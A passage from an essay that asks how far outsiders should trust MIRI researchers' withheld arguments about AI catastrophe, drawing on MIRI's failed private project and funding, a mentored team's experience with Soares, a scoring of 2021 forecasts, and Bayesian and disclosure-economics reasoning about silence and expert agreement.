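Soares used Michael Faraday as his precedent for an intuition that comes before its explanation, and in some ways it's a good one. James Clerk Maxwell took Faraday's intuitions very seriously. In a preface quoted in Skulls in the Stars' *Maxwell on Faraday* (2009), he recalls deciding to read no mathematics about electricity until he had read through Faraday's *Experimental Researches*. A passage reprinted by In Compliance shows that he came to think Faraday's way of thinking was mathematical too, although it didn't use the usual symbols. Faraday pictured lines of force filling all of space, while the mathematicians pictured objects attracting each other at a distance.

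Other capable people weren't convinced. William Whewell, a historian of science who had helped Faraday coin the words "anode" and "cathode", discussed Faraday's results on electrical induction but called the idea of action along curved lines a vague theory. He thought the older mathematical account might explain the same results. His doubt was reasonable, and Maxwell later concluded that neither side had been wrong.

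But Whewell could accept Faraday's experiments without sharing his picture of lines of force. In 1821 Faraday discovered that a wire carrying a current would circle a magnet. The effect wasn't obvious at first. *The Origins of Replication in Science* (2018) recounts that when the historian David Gooding repeated the early work from Faraday's notebooks, the magnetic needle jumped about chaotically. Faraday had rebuilt the set-up repeatedly until the circular motion was clear, and he ended with a large apparatus for demonstrations. He also sent small working versions to other scientists, so even someone who thought lines of force were nonsense could watch the wire go round.

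Soares also mentioned Archimedes, who used ideas from calculus about two thousand years before anyone formalized it. He found some of his results by imagining shapes on a balance, but he then proved them with ordinary geometry, so other mathematicians could check them.

MIRI had much less to show. Soares wrote in 2018 that outsiders would have to recognize its progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Its published result on logical induction, which mathematicians can check, is evidence that MIRI could do original work, but not about what a superintelligence would want.

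Precedents chosen from the history of science are also a biased sample, because people remember the intuitions that worked. Soares imagined someone in 1998 who felt strongly that AI was dangerous but talked nonsense when pressed. He wrote that serious scientists would have been unmoved, and correct to think the person's concepts were incoherent, but he believes the feeling was right. By his own account, then, outsiders can be right to discount a conviction that later turns out to be true.

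### Learning by immersion

People may need to spend time with an outlook before they understand it if nobody can explain it quickly. Soares wrote in 2018 that many people who come across MIRI's ideas find them weird or silly and never change their minds. He said others start out the same way but find, after "some months or years" of exposure, that the outlook makes a lot of unexpected sense. He recommended books, workshops, or spending time with people around MIRI, and told readers to consider whether a change of mind would come from real insight or from being "tricked by false-but-compelling ideas".

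That warning was honest but hard to act on. People who have been persuaded feel that they understand something new, but Kahneman's confidence in his assessments of officer candidates shows that this feeling is weak evidence.

Yudkowsky said he would change his mind at once instead of going through the process, and he gave the same advice about the brain analogy. But expecting a process to change your mind isn't always evidence for the new belief. Someone who expects that two years in a monastery would make them devout, for example, hasn't learned anything about whether God exists.

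An outsider can learn little about whether an outlook is correct from agreement among people who have immersed themselves in it and stayed. Suppose 1,000 people immerse themselves in an outlook. If it's correct, 300 come to accept it, and if it's false but compelling, 200 do. The rest leave. An outsider who questions those who stayed will find almost everyone in agreement in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The proportion of the original 1,000 who accepted the outlook would be more informative, but only to someone who knew what proportion to expect from a true outlook and from a false one. The converts' opinions also aren't independent evidence, since they read the same essays and talk to each other.

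MIRI also hired researchers whose research taste was already close to its own. It used to require an extremely close match, and in 2018 it still wanted a fairly close one. A small team has good reason to hire this way, but it makes agreement within the team even less surprising.

Medical schools also select and immerse their students, and doctors mostly agree with each other, but their judgments can be checked against whether patients recover. Without an outside check, trained observers can all make the same serious mistake. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays, which people detected by watching for a slight brightening of a faint light. Dozens of scientists reported seeing it, and believers told those who couldn't that they needed to train their eyes. The next year the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and secretly removed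 a prism that the experiment depended on, and the experimenters went on reporting the same results.

An outsider could learn more from people who have absorbed MIRI's outlook well enough to restate it to Yudkowsky's satisfaction, including those who then left. It would count in the outlook's favor if most of them still accepted it after years of working elsewhere, and against it if many rejected it and pointed to the same gap. Ngo had partly absorbed the outlook by the end of the debate. He thought he could produce analogies for Yudkowsky's idea about as good as one of Soares's, but he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky found the idea more compelling because he understood it better or because he trusted abstractions more. Researchers who later worked under Soares had more time to answer that question.

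## What record do those who withheld their reasons have?

MIRI's most important private project, begun in 2017, was a search for a way to build AI that people could align from the start, without relying on gradient descent. In its December 2020 update, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main work.

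### Three possible causes

Soares gave three possible explanations but didn't know which was right: MIRI might have carried out the project badly, the problem might be inherently difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. He also felt the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

These explanations have different consequences for his pessimism about AI. If MIRI simply did the work badly, we learn almost nothing about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. If the problem is inherently difficult, that supports him, although it's evidence about only one approach. A flawed theory would count against him if his prediction of catastrophe also relies on it. Outsiders can't tell how much the project and the prediction have in common, because MIRI published only an outline of the project.

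MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about other people's proposals. That's consistent, since the failure of their own project didn't show that anyone else's would work. But they had chosen that project over those proposals, so a reader could reasonably trust their judgment a little less.

The change should be small, because the project was ambitious and likely to fail anyway. Suppose it had a 10% chance of success if MIRI's theory was right and a 2% chance if it was wrong. The chance of failure would then be 90% if the theory was right and 98% if it was wrong, so the failure is only weak evidence against the theory. A success would have been much stronger evidence for it.

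In December 2019, MIRI reported that it felt it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, its leaders gave up on the project as their main work. Their sense of progress had been unreliable, and outside critics might have corrected it sooner if they could have read the research.

On the other hand, MIRI announced the failure plainly. An organization that used secrecy to protect its income could have kept reporting steady progress, and no outsider could have contradicted it. MIRI also chose not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter and said it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. This is good evidence that its leaders report bad news honestly, but not that their theories are correct.

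Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the project. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Meanwhile, MIRI had published other work, such as Cartesian frames, a mathematical framework for describing agents and their surroundings. But it warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so outsiders couldn't judge the rest by it.

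A MIRI employee has since written, in a personal capacity, that people there seem pretty well calibrated when they estimate a project's chance of working out. Outsiders would need a list of past estimates and outcomes to check this, and the employee didn't provide one.

### Donors who couldn't see the work

MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because it moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. It spent about $17 million on all its activities from 2018 to 2020, but the cost of the failed project alone isn't public.

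In the same update, MIRI listed $4.38 million in support from Open Philanthropy that year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from other contributors. Open Philanthropy supplied more than two thirds of the total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also just awarded MIRI $563,000, which may or may not be part of the $903,000.

Before the secrecy began, Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in some detail. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the research. Open Philanthropy's *machine intelligence research institute general support 2017* (2017) then announced $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher, who could review it because MIRI had written it up for others to read. Most of the advice Open Philanthropy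 received still left it skeptical, but it now saw a more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

The later grants came with much less explanation. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750. Both times it said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the members as staff and trusted outside advisers, who reviewed organizations' submissions and then met to discuss them.

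Committee members may have seen some of MIRI's private research, but Open Philanthropy didn't say so in either announcement. The grants show that informed people thought MIRI was worth supporting, but they aren't an expert endorsement of the private research, because the only technical reasons Open Philanthropy gave were about work it had seen before MIRI adopted its nondisclosure policy.

Even the size of the 2020 grant is unclear. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, lists it as $6,243,750 in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020), which is $1.46 million less than Open Philanthropy's figure. Open Philanthropy may have added money later and changed its published figure, as it did some months after the 2019 grant.

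One individual donor, who reviewed AI safety charities every year, took the opposite view. The donor had given to MIRI for many years because its work seemed groundbreaking and hard to replace, but stopped in 2018 because they could not continue "in good faith" without more disclosure. The donor thought MIRI might be doing valuable secret research, but it might also have failed to produce anything publishable, or its staff might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets.

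The donor found this awkward. Anyone who funds people for saying "trust me" will sooner or later fund a charlatan, but refusing to fund secret work pressures researchers to publish things that may be dangerous. Large donors could perhaps read the work and vouch for it, but the donor knew of no such arrangement. The donor also remembered something MIRI had decided not to publish in 2010. As far as the donor knew, MIRI had never released it and might have forgotten it.

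A reader of the 2019 review defended MIRI by arguing that secrecy hadn't removed much scrutiny, since hardly anyone had checked its work closely when it was public. The reader also found MIRI's lukewarm account of its own progress reassuring, because a group trying to deceive people would have sounded more cheerful. Someone else replied that Open Philanthropy had checked the public work and had increased its funding because of what it found. That's a good reply, because a careful review by one expert can matter more than casual reading by many people.

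The donor declined to give again in 2020, shortly before MIRI announced the failure. The donor's first suspicion was closest to the truth, but this doesn't show special foresight, because the donor would have refused to fund the secret research even if it had been going very well.

### A year of working with Soares

Soares's private ideas had another test between 2022 and 2023, when he mentored a team that set out to characterize the sharp left turn. In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Thomas Kwa says he joined because a teammate, Vivek Hebbar, had impressed him, and he thought Hebbar's work with Soares might lead to something exceptional. For example, Soares might understand dangers that other researchers were neglecting, or the team might write a clear account of his views.

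But Soares wouldn't tell the team most of his detailed models, because they were too close to insights about capabilities. According to Kwa, he saw some benefit in sharing them, but reasoned that good researchers could do good work without them and that the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. So the team had to work out how Soares thought without knowing most of these models.

The arrangement made learning harder in other ways. The team talked to Soares for about one week in six, around four hours a day. For most of the year, it picked up problems, found them intractable or irrelevant, and dropped them after a few days or months. Frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, Kwa cut his hours to a quarter in March 2023.

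Kwa also found Soares hard to follow. When the team proposed training an AI to have some property useful for alignment, Soares tried to point out that the AI might not learn it well. He compared this to training Kwa to predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, which wouldn't enable Kwa to beat grandmasters. Kwa found the comparison unhelpful. He also complained that Soares and Yudkowsky state very surprising views as if they were obvious, without really explaining them.

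Soares seemed distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood or taken a wrong approach, and Kwa believes this conditioned the team to disagree with him less. Kwa had a number of disagreements and thought he could be persuaded on about a third of them, but was too afraid to raise them all. If even people who work with Soares hold back their objections, he won't hear some of the best ones, and outsiders judging his ideas can't take his colleagues' silence as agreement.

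#### What the team found

Kwa had joined partly because he thought Soares might have noticed ways for alignment to fail that everyone else had missed. Kwa later learned that the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, was already thinking about them.

Near the end, the team talked to an outside researcher whom Kwa calls Buck. He pointed out enough problems with the team's research and its plan for having an impact that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists for it to expect easy discoveries. Kwa had found that the rules on sharing discouraged the team from telling anyone anything, because it first had to trace which parts of an insight had come from Soares. Under looser rules, the team might have heard Buck's objection months earlier.

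It never produced a thorough account of the sharp left turn. Kwa describes the sharp left turn as the observation that capabilities sometimes generalize further than alignment, plus a claim that practical AGI designs will very probably meet the conditions for this. He doesn't consider it a well-defined failure. Soares has models of why it happens, but Kwa hadn't heard some of them and wasn't sure he believed the others.

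Even so, a year of close contact had made Soares's 2022 post seem "perfectly natural" to Kwa instead of vague, though he gave it less than an 80% chance of being basically true.

Kwa could describe part of Soares's method. A researcher starts with two conflicting intuitions, for example that something must be possible and that it can't be. They then work through concrete cases and try to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. Kwa got better at the second step but never learned the first. The intuitions that other members tried to share seemed to him either dumb or inscrutable. He suspected that others, who had met Soares more often, might be better at it.

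#### More favorable accounts

Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found it strongly positive and learned more in about six months than in any other part of life. Gillen thought it was odd to complain about a lack of concrete problems, since turning vague confusions into concrete problems was a large part of the skill they were supposed to learn. But Gillen also called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and guessed that poor communication with Soares had roughly doubled the time it took.

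Gillen gave a good example of what the team learned. Gillen wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs about the world without changing what its goal meant. The first version kept its beliefs in a network of variables so that it could replace one part with a more detailed one. Peter Barnett (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing that led to another problem, because the agent then had to model its own future planning.

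That led Gillen to the questions behind some of MIRI's older published work, including logical induction. Gillen came away with much more respect for the work but no insights that were new to other people. The exercise suggests that Soares's method can lead a beginner to real problems. It also shows that people can learn part of his outlook from published research, without knowing any secrets.

Hebbar, whose interest in the subject had started the project, was still "somewhat excited" about a direction he had begun around the end of June 2023. He said he definitely wouldn't have found it without Soares. He thought a person could have a good enough feel for an unformalized problem to work on it without being able to convey that feel to anyone else. This may well be true, but outsiders still have to wait for results.

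Peter Barnett's view fell between Kwa's and Gillen's. Barnett was disappointed and thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising. Soares later seemed to think that the goal from the beginning had been to understand cognition, but Barnett didn't remember that. The team understood what Soares wanted much better from about June 2023, but by then it was too late.

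Barnett still felt much better at thinking about alignment than a year earlier, and could partly imitate Soares's reasons for expecting a proposal to fail. Barnett doubted that anyone could get this picture of the problem from MIRI's public writing alone. But Barnett was also stepping back to decide what to believe, and was less pessimistic than MIRI about explaining things. Barnett thought that someone who is correct should be able to convince other alignment researchers by talking to them.

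Soares read only a little of the dialogue before commenting, and he thought it left out how the project began. As he remembered it, Hebbar had asked him to mentor a group of friends. Soares was happy to give them money but reluctant to give much attention. They settled for occasional mentoring and gave it what he called a "sad/grudging shot". He also said that his own hopes weren't driving the project. When Kwa wanted to learn from experiments on a small language model, Soares told him to follow his curiosity, but added that he, Soares, would be doing such work himself if he saw a way to solve alignment with it.

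His explanation is fair. The team was inexperienced, it had limited access to him, and he had never expected much from it. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that his private models are wrong, and better evidence that they are hard to pass on, even to willing people who spend months trying. An outsider who reads a few essays shouldn't expect to do better.

### Garfinkel's review of Yudkowsky's forecasts

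Yudkowsky has been making public predictions for much longer. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, reviewed some of them and argued that people were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk from AI.

Garfinkel noted that in 1999 Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, no later than 2010, and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he had thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that a small project might leap far ahead of everyone else without much computing power.

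Commenters objected that these examples were cherry-picked, and Garfinkel acknowledged that he had concentrated on the failures. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first prediction, and he had long since disowned what he wrote in 2001 and earlier. A fair record would also include that he took AI risk seriously many years before most researchers did.

The 2008 claim is harder to excuse on grounds of youth, because Yudkowsky was nearly 30 by then and the claim closely resembles the one he and Soares make today about a sharp left turn. He later told Ngo that the 2008 argument had been about the wrong subject. He has also admitted that his long skepticism about neural networks was a mistake.

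Yudkowsky has also changed his mind about more important things. MIRI began in 2000 as an effort to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent machine would be more moral. He decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. This shows that he can abandon a central belief, but also that he once held a badly mistaken one.

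The MIRI employee who described its calibration also defended this record. The employee said Yudkowsky had always treated his guesses about how people would build AGI as unreliable and unimportant to his main conclusion. The employee compared this to predicting that Stockfish, a chess program far better than any human, will win a game without being able to predict its moves.

The comparison explains how someone could correctly predict an outcome while being wrong about the steps leading to it. But we know that Stockfish wins because it has played a huge number of games, and we have no such record for a superintelligence. The defense also rules out counting Yudkowsky's successful predictions about the steps as support for his conclusion, if his failed ones don't count against it.

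When MIRI explained its 2023 shift towards policy work, it described two of its more recent surprises. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected, which made some of the staff more pessimistic. The public and policymakers had also been more receptive to warnings about extinction than MIRI expected, which gave those staff a little hope.

### The 2021 debate, five years later

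The 2021 conversations allow a fairer comparison, because Yudkowsky and the people he argued with were looking at the same technology at the same time. Few of them gave probabilities, so most of the scores below are rough.

| Statement in 2021 | Position in late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends | A proof produced with AI appeared in November 2026 | Right |
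| Yudkowsky: designing nanomachinery is a different order of problem | Nobody has announced an AI that can do it | Holds so far |
| Yudkowsky: if a design can't use extra computation while it runs, people will probably invent a better one | Reasoning models have done this since 2024 | Right |
| Yudkowsky: the story of AI will probably contain odd thresholds | Progress is very fast, but without a clear jump | Unsettled |
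| Ngo: extra computation does little for a trained network | True in 2021, but no longer | Overtaken |
| Ngo: humans will fill in for what AI can't do, which will smooth its impact | Broadly fits events so far | Holds so far |
| Ngo: AGI will take longer than he had thought | Progress has been fast, but he gave no date | Can't be scored |

Yudkowsky said only that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI's help was compatible with his model, and he gave no date or probability. The statement looks impressive now because many people in 2021 would have been surprised to hear that AI would help prove the hypothesis within about five years. But his ranking treats mathematics as a shallower problem than science, and plenty of people without a secret theory would have agreed, since a computer can check a proof while a new machine has to work in the physical world.

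He deserves more credit for expecting people to get around the limits on computation that Ngo had relied on. They did so within about three years, mostly by training the same general kind of network differently.

The evidence so far slightly favors Ngo on whether AI progress is smooth. METR's reported doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete was about seven months in March 2025 and has roughly halved since, but people could see the acceleration coming from one model to the next. Yudkowsky could still turn out to be right, since his argument never required the threshold to come by 2026.

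One forecast from that period did include probabilities. In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance and Christiano less than 8%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

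Yudkowsky had given the actual outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so he won that comparison. But both had thought the result unlikely, and it was a single question. It also concerned how quickly capabilities would grow, and someone could forecast that very well and still be wrong about whether a capable AI would be aligned.

Outsiders can't confidently credit any of these scores to Yudkowsky's withheld theory. He doesn't appear to have published his 2021 list of what GPT-3 lacked, even though AI systems have changed enormously since then. The closest thing is two weaknesses that he and Soares name in the supplement to their book. Outsiders don't know whether either weakness was on the list, so they can't count them as successes or failures.

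## How far should an undisclosed argument move an outsider?

When someone says "I have a strong argument that I can't share", an outsider learns that this person finds the argument strong and that they won't explain it. Both facts are evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh them. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false, so a 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3.

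### A worked example

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 100 able, sincere people each believe they have a strong argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, but only 5 of the arguments are sound. People with sound arguments decline to share them 80% of the time, and the others decline 40% of the time. So 4 people with sound arguments and 38 with unsound ones decline. A listener who meets one of these 42 people should put the chance that the argument is sound at 4 in 42, or about 9.5%.

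The formula gives the same answer. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 80% ÷ 40% = 2, so the odds become 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5%.

What the listener really wants to know is how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose they would put it at 80% if the argument is sound and 20% otherwise. Before the speaker refuses to explain, their estimate is:

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

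After the refusal, it is:

0.095 × 80% + 0.905 × 20% = 25.7%

Now suppose that 30 of the 100 arguments are sound, and leave everything else the same.

| Sound arguments out of 100 | Chance of soundness after a refusal | Risk of catastrophe before the refusal | Risk after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5% | 23% | 25.7% |
| 30 | 46.2% | 38% | 47.7% |

The likelihood ratio is 2 in both rows, but the refusal adds less than 3 points in one and almost 10 in the other. Raising the base rate from 5 to 30 percent adds 15 points even before any refusal. A listener should therefore think mostly about how often similar speakers turn out to be right, and much less about how to interpret the refusal.

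A ratio of 2 is probably too high, because people whose theory is wrong can fear publishing it just as much as people whose theory is right. If audiences admire secrecy, people with weak arguments may even learn to refuse to share them more often than people with strong ones, in which case a refusal should slightly lower the listener's estimate.

In the example, only one of the 58 people willing to share has a sound argument, so an offer to explain lowers the chance of soundness from 5% to 1.7%. This does little harm, because the listener can then read the argument and judge it directly. If a refusal to explain raises the chance, an offer must lower it, by the rule about expected evidence that Yudkowsky described in 2007. A listener who would be equally impressed by a refusal or an offer is therefore making a mistake.

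### Finding a base rate

In a 2022 forum discussion about MIRI's secrecy, one participant argued that without further evidence, outsiders should consider it very unlikely that any particular AI researcher has secrets that could produce AGI. Many people in the field say they have such secrets. Many of them have fairly impressive achievements, but nothing close to what an outsider would need to see before taking the claim seriously.

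This is a good argument about recipes for AGI. If 1,000 researchers think they have the missing idea and at most 5 are right, the base rate is no more than half a percent. But a warning can be sound without containing a recipe, and any number of people can give a sound warning. The base rate for "I have a good reason to expect a catastrophe" should therefore be higher than for "I know how to build AGI". Yudkowsky's claim is in between, since he said he had a detailed picture of what GPT-3 lacked but didn't say he could build what was missing.

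In a related 2019 discussion, someone pointed out that forecasts of how AI will reach human level are rarely correct, and that safety researchers have no obvious advantage over thoughtful machine learning researchers in making them. That would put the base rate for a theory like Yudkowsky's nearer to 5% than to 30%. His own forecasting record is too mixed to change that estimate much in either direction.

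### When silence suggests a weak hand

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers who can prove the quality of their goods for free will usually do so. Suppose ten used cars have quality scores from 1 to 10, and each point is worth $1,000 to a buyer. Each seller knows their car's score and can prove it with a free certificate. If nobody shows a certificate, buyers will pay the average value, $5,500. Sellers whose cars score 6 or more can get a higher price by showing their certificates, so they do. Buyers then realize that the remaining cars score 5 or less and will pay only $3,000, so the sellers with a 4 or a 5 show their certificates too. This continues until only the seller of the worst car has any reason to stay silent.

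If sharing is free, then, silence suggests that what is withheld is weak. Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. Suppose a certificate costs $2,000. The owners of the best cars still buy one, but a seller whose car scores 5 would be left with $3,000, the same price buyers will pay without a certificate. Sellers of cars scoring 1 to 5 therefore go without certificates, and some of those cars are decent. If a certificate costs $5,000, no seller gets one, so buyers can infer nothing from its absence.

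In 1985, Ronald Dye considered a different complication, that the listener may not know whether the other side has anything to disclose. Suppose certificates are free again, but half the sellers at each score have never had their car inspected and don't know its score. A silent seller may then be hiding a bad score or have no score to show, and buyers will pay about $4,600 for the car.

Someone who sincerely believes that publishing an argument would help others build dangerous AI has a strong reason to withhold it even if it is excellent, so listeners shouldn't hold the silence against them. This applies even if the belief is mistaken, just as a seller who wrongly thinks that a certificate costs $5,000 will keep quiet about a very good car. Yudkowsky's fear seems sincere, since MIRI made real sacrifices to follow the same policy for years. His sincerity removes a reason for suspicion without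 adding a reason to believe him.

Dye's complication also applies, because an outsider often can't tell whether a speaker has a finished argument or an unarticulated conviction. Someone who has no argument to write down isn't hiding a weak one, but they have given the listener only their opinion.

Some parts of an argument are also riskier to share than others. Yudkowsky worries about publishing ideas about what makes a mind more capable. If he had a much better argument about why an AI's goals would go wrong, and it revealed nothing about capabilities, he would have little reason to withhold it. So a reader who finds his published argument about goals weak can reasonably assume he doesn't have a much stronger one.

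Many people don't reason about silence in this way. The economist Geanakoplos (2021) compares the ideal reasoner of economic models to Sherlock Holmes. He compares most real people to Dr. Watson, because they usually take signals at face value and often take no notice when something doesn't happen. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people weren't suspicious enough of those who chose not to disclose a number.

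An outsider can also read too much into silence. In the 1970s American officials said that the Space Shuttle would make spaceflight cheap. Soviet analysts found that the figures didn't support this. They trusted the Americans to have a good reason, so they suspected a secret military purpose rather than a bad decision. That purpose probably didn't exist, but the Soviet Union spent heavily to build a similar shuttle, Buran, which flew once, in 1988, without a crew.

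### Judging the speaker instead of the argument

Someone who can't judge an argument may still be able to judge the people who disagree about it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between two experts:

1. the arguments they give, and how they answer each other
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what other experts think of their expertise, including their credentials
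4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Laypeople can learn something from a debate even if they can't follow the technical points. If one expert keeps answering the other's evidence and the other never answers back, that is some sign that the first expert knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are much less reliable signs, because people can practice them. By this test Ngo did better on the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because Yudkowsky offered no rival explanation. But a layperson can't count Yudkowsky's silence as a defeat, because he had another reason for it.

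Goldman calls a statement esoteric if laypeople are in no position to know whether it is true. Some statements stop being esoteric with time. In 2000 only an expert could tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. This is how laypeople can come to know an expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be their best evidence.

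A withheld argument is harder to judge than the cases Goldman had in mind, because other experts can't assess it either. Unless the speaker has shown them the argument in private, they can only agree with or praise the speaker's other work. In one case, outsiders could later check such praise. In April 2022, a reader of a private draft of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting doom called it so informative that they would have given several months of their life to read it. Yudkowsky published a version that June. At least one other reader found that it made assertions with little support and skipped important topics, and gave up before the end. A recommendation from someone who already shares much of the speaker's outlook may not show whether the argument will convince other people.

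Interests are often easier to find out about than expertise. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Yudkowsky and Soares lead an organization whose donors worry about AI, and they have a book to sell. The AI companies have vastly more money at stake on the other side. Anyone who has warned of a disaster for twenty years would also find it painful to discover that they were wrong, which can bias them even if no money is involved. Since both sides have something to lose, their interests give an outsider little reason to trust one over the other.

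*Experts* reaches a mixed conclusion, and some later philosophers are more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices have little hope of settling a technical question themselves, but recommends giving up on Goldman's problem too. That pessimism is mostly right for undisclosed arguments. A layperson can rule out some speakers who are clearly biased or often wrong, but the rest may still disagree.

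### Counting the same opinion twice

An outsider may feel more confident on learning that a dozen intelligent people agree with Yudkowsky. Goldman explains when this is a mistake with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. For two believers, the likelihood ratio is:

ratio for the first believer × (chance that the second agrees with the first if the claim is true ÷ chance that the second agrees with the first if it is false)

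A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the part in brackets is 1 and the follower's opinion adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who accepts 80% of the guru's beliefs, or only 40%, if they are just as likely to accept a false belief as a true one.

The mistake can be very large. In the earlier example, one person's refusal to explain a conviction had a ratio of 2 and raised the chance that the argument was sound from 5% to 9.5%. If five people say they have a strong argument they can't share, and the listener treats them as independent, the ratio is 2⁵ = 32 and the chance rises to about 63%. If four of them have adopted the fifth person's belief, the chance should stay at 9.5%.

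Most real colleagues fall somewhere in between. Suppose a second person would agree with the first 90% of the time if the argument were sound and 60% of the time if it weren't. Their agreement has a ratio of 1.5 and raises the chance from 9.5% to about 14%. Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add something. The second person may have reached it by a separate route, such as a different experiment. Or they may have heard the first person's reasons, looked for objections the first person hadn't considered, and found answers to them.

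Other people are unlikely to have checked a withheld argument for flaws or reached it independently. Soares kept most of his detailed models even from the team he mentored, so its members couldn't have looked for flaws in them. Someone like Byrnes, who rejects the comparison with evolution and worries about alignment for his own reasons, adds more support to the public case than several people who learned it from Yudkowsky, but he adds none to the arguments Yudkowsky withheld.

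A less obvious kind of double counting occurs when a listener updates on a speaker's full confidence, which usually rests partly on published reasons the listener may have already weighed. Suppose a speaker puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% but would put it at 70% on the public arguments alone. Their private reasons have then raised their odds from 7:3 to 9:1, a factor of almost 4. A listener who has read the same public arguments and put the risk at 20% should multiply their own odds by only that factor, which would take them to about 49% if they trusted the private reasons completely. If they think there's a 10% chance that those reasons are sound, and would otherwise stay at 20%, they should end up at about 23%.

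Listeners can do this calculation only if the speaker says how much of their confidence comes from private reasons. Someone in the 2019 discussion suggested that a researcher could publish a forecast and say roughly what share of it rested on technical views they wouldn't explain. This would reveal very little, and it would stop readers from counting the public arguments twice.

### Agreement without reasons

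Some people think that an able person's conclusion is strong evidence even without the reasons, and they can cite a theorem from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It concerns two people who start with the same prior, meaning they would give every claim the same probability if they had the same information. Each then learns something different. If their new estimates of a claim's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because each person must know the other's estimate, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

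To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Carla puts a claim at 70%. Then anything she might have seen, consistent with what is common knowledge between her and Dev, would lead her to say 70%, so the average over all those possibilities is also 70%. If it were also common knowledge that Dev puts the claim at 40%, the same reasoning would make that average 40%. But they started with the same prior, so there is only one average, and their estimates must be equal.

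*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how two such people could reach agreement by telling each other only their estimates. Suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and there is a prize if it is the 1 or the 4. Carla learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Dev learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1.

1. Carla says that the chance of a prize is 1/2, as she would have done with a high card too.
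2. Dev knows that the card isn't the 4, so he says 1/3.
3. Carla says 1/2 again.
4. Dev realizes that if Carla had seen a high card, his answer would have told her it was the 3, and she would have dropped to zero. So the card is low, and he moves to 1/2.

Dev changed his mind because Carla didn't change hers. Two people may repeat conflicting estimates for any number of rounds before one of them suddenly revises theirs. So if Yudkowsky hears all of Ngo's objections and doesn't change his mind, a perfectly rational listener could learn something from that.

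This seems to support deferring to people who won't explain themselves. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, which Econlib (2015) quotes, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson write that someone's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". But they add that Aumann's result needs many strong assumptions. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman (2015) identifies four assumptions that the proof uses but Aumann's statement of the theorem omits.

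Even ideal reasoners can agree on an estimate that they would reject if they shared their evidence. Suppose that Carla sees the result of one fair coin toss, Dev sees the result of another, and they win a prize if the coins match. Each puts the chance of winning at 1/2, so they agree immediately. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether they had won. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. Usually each possible piece of evidence leads to a slightly different estimate, so an exact estimate reveals the evidence behind it. But people have to report exact estimates for this to work, and "about 90%" is not exact enough.

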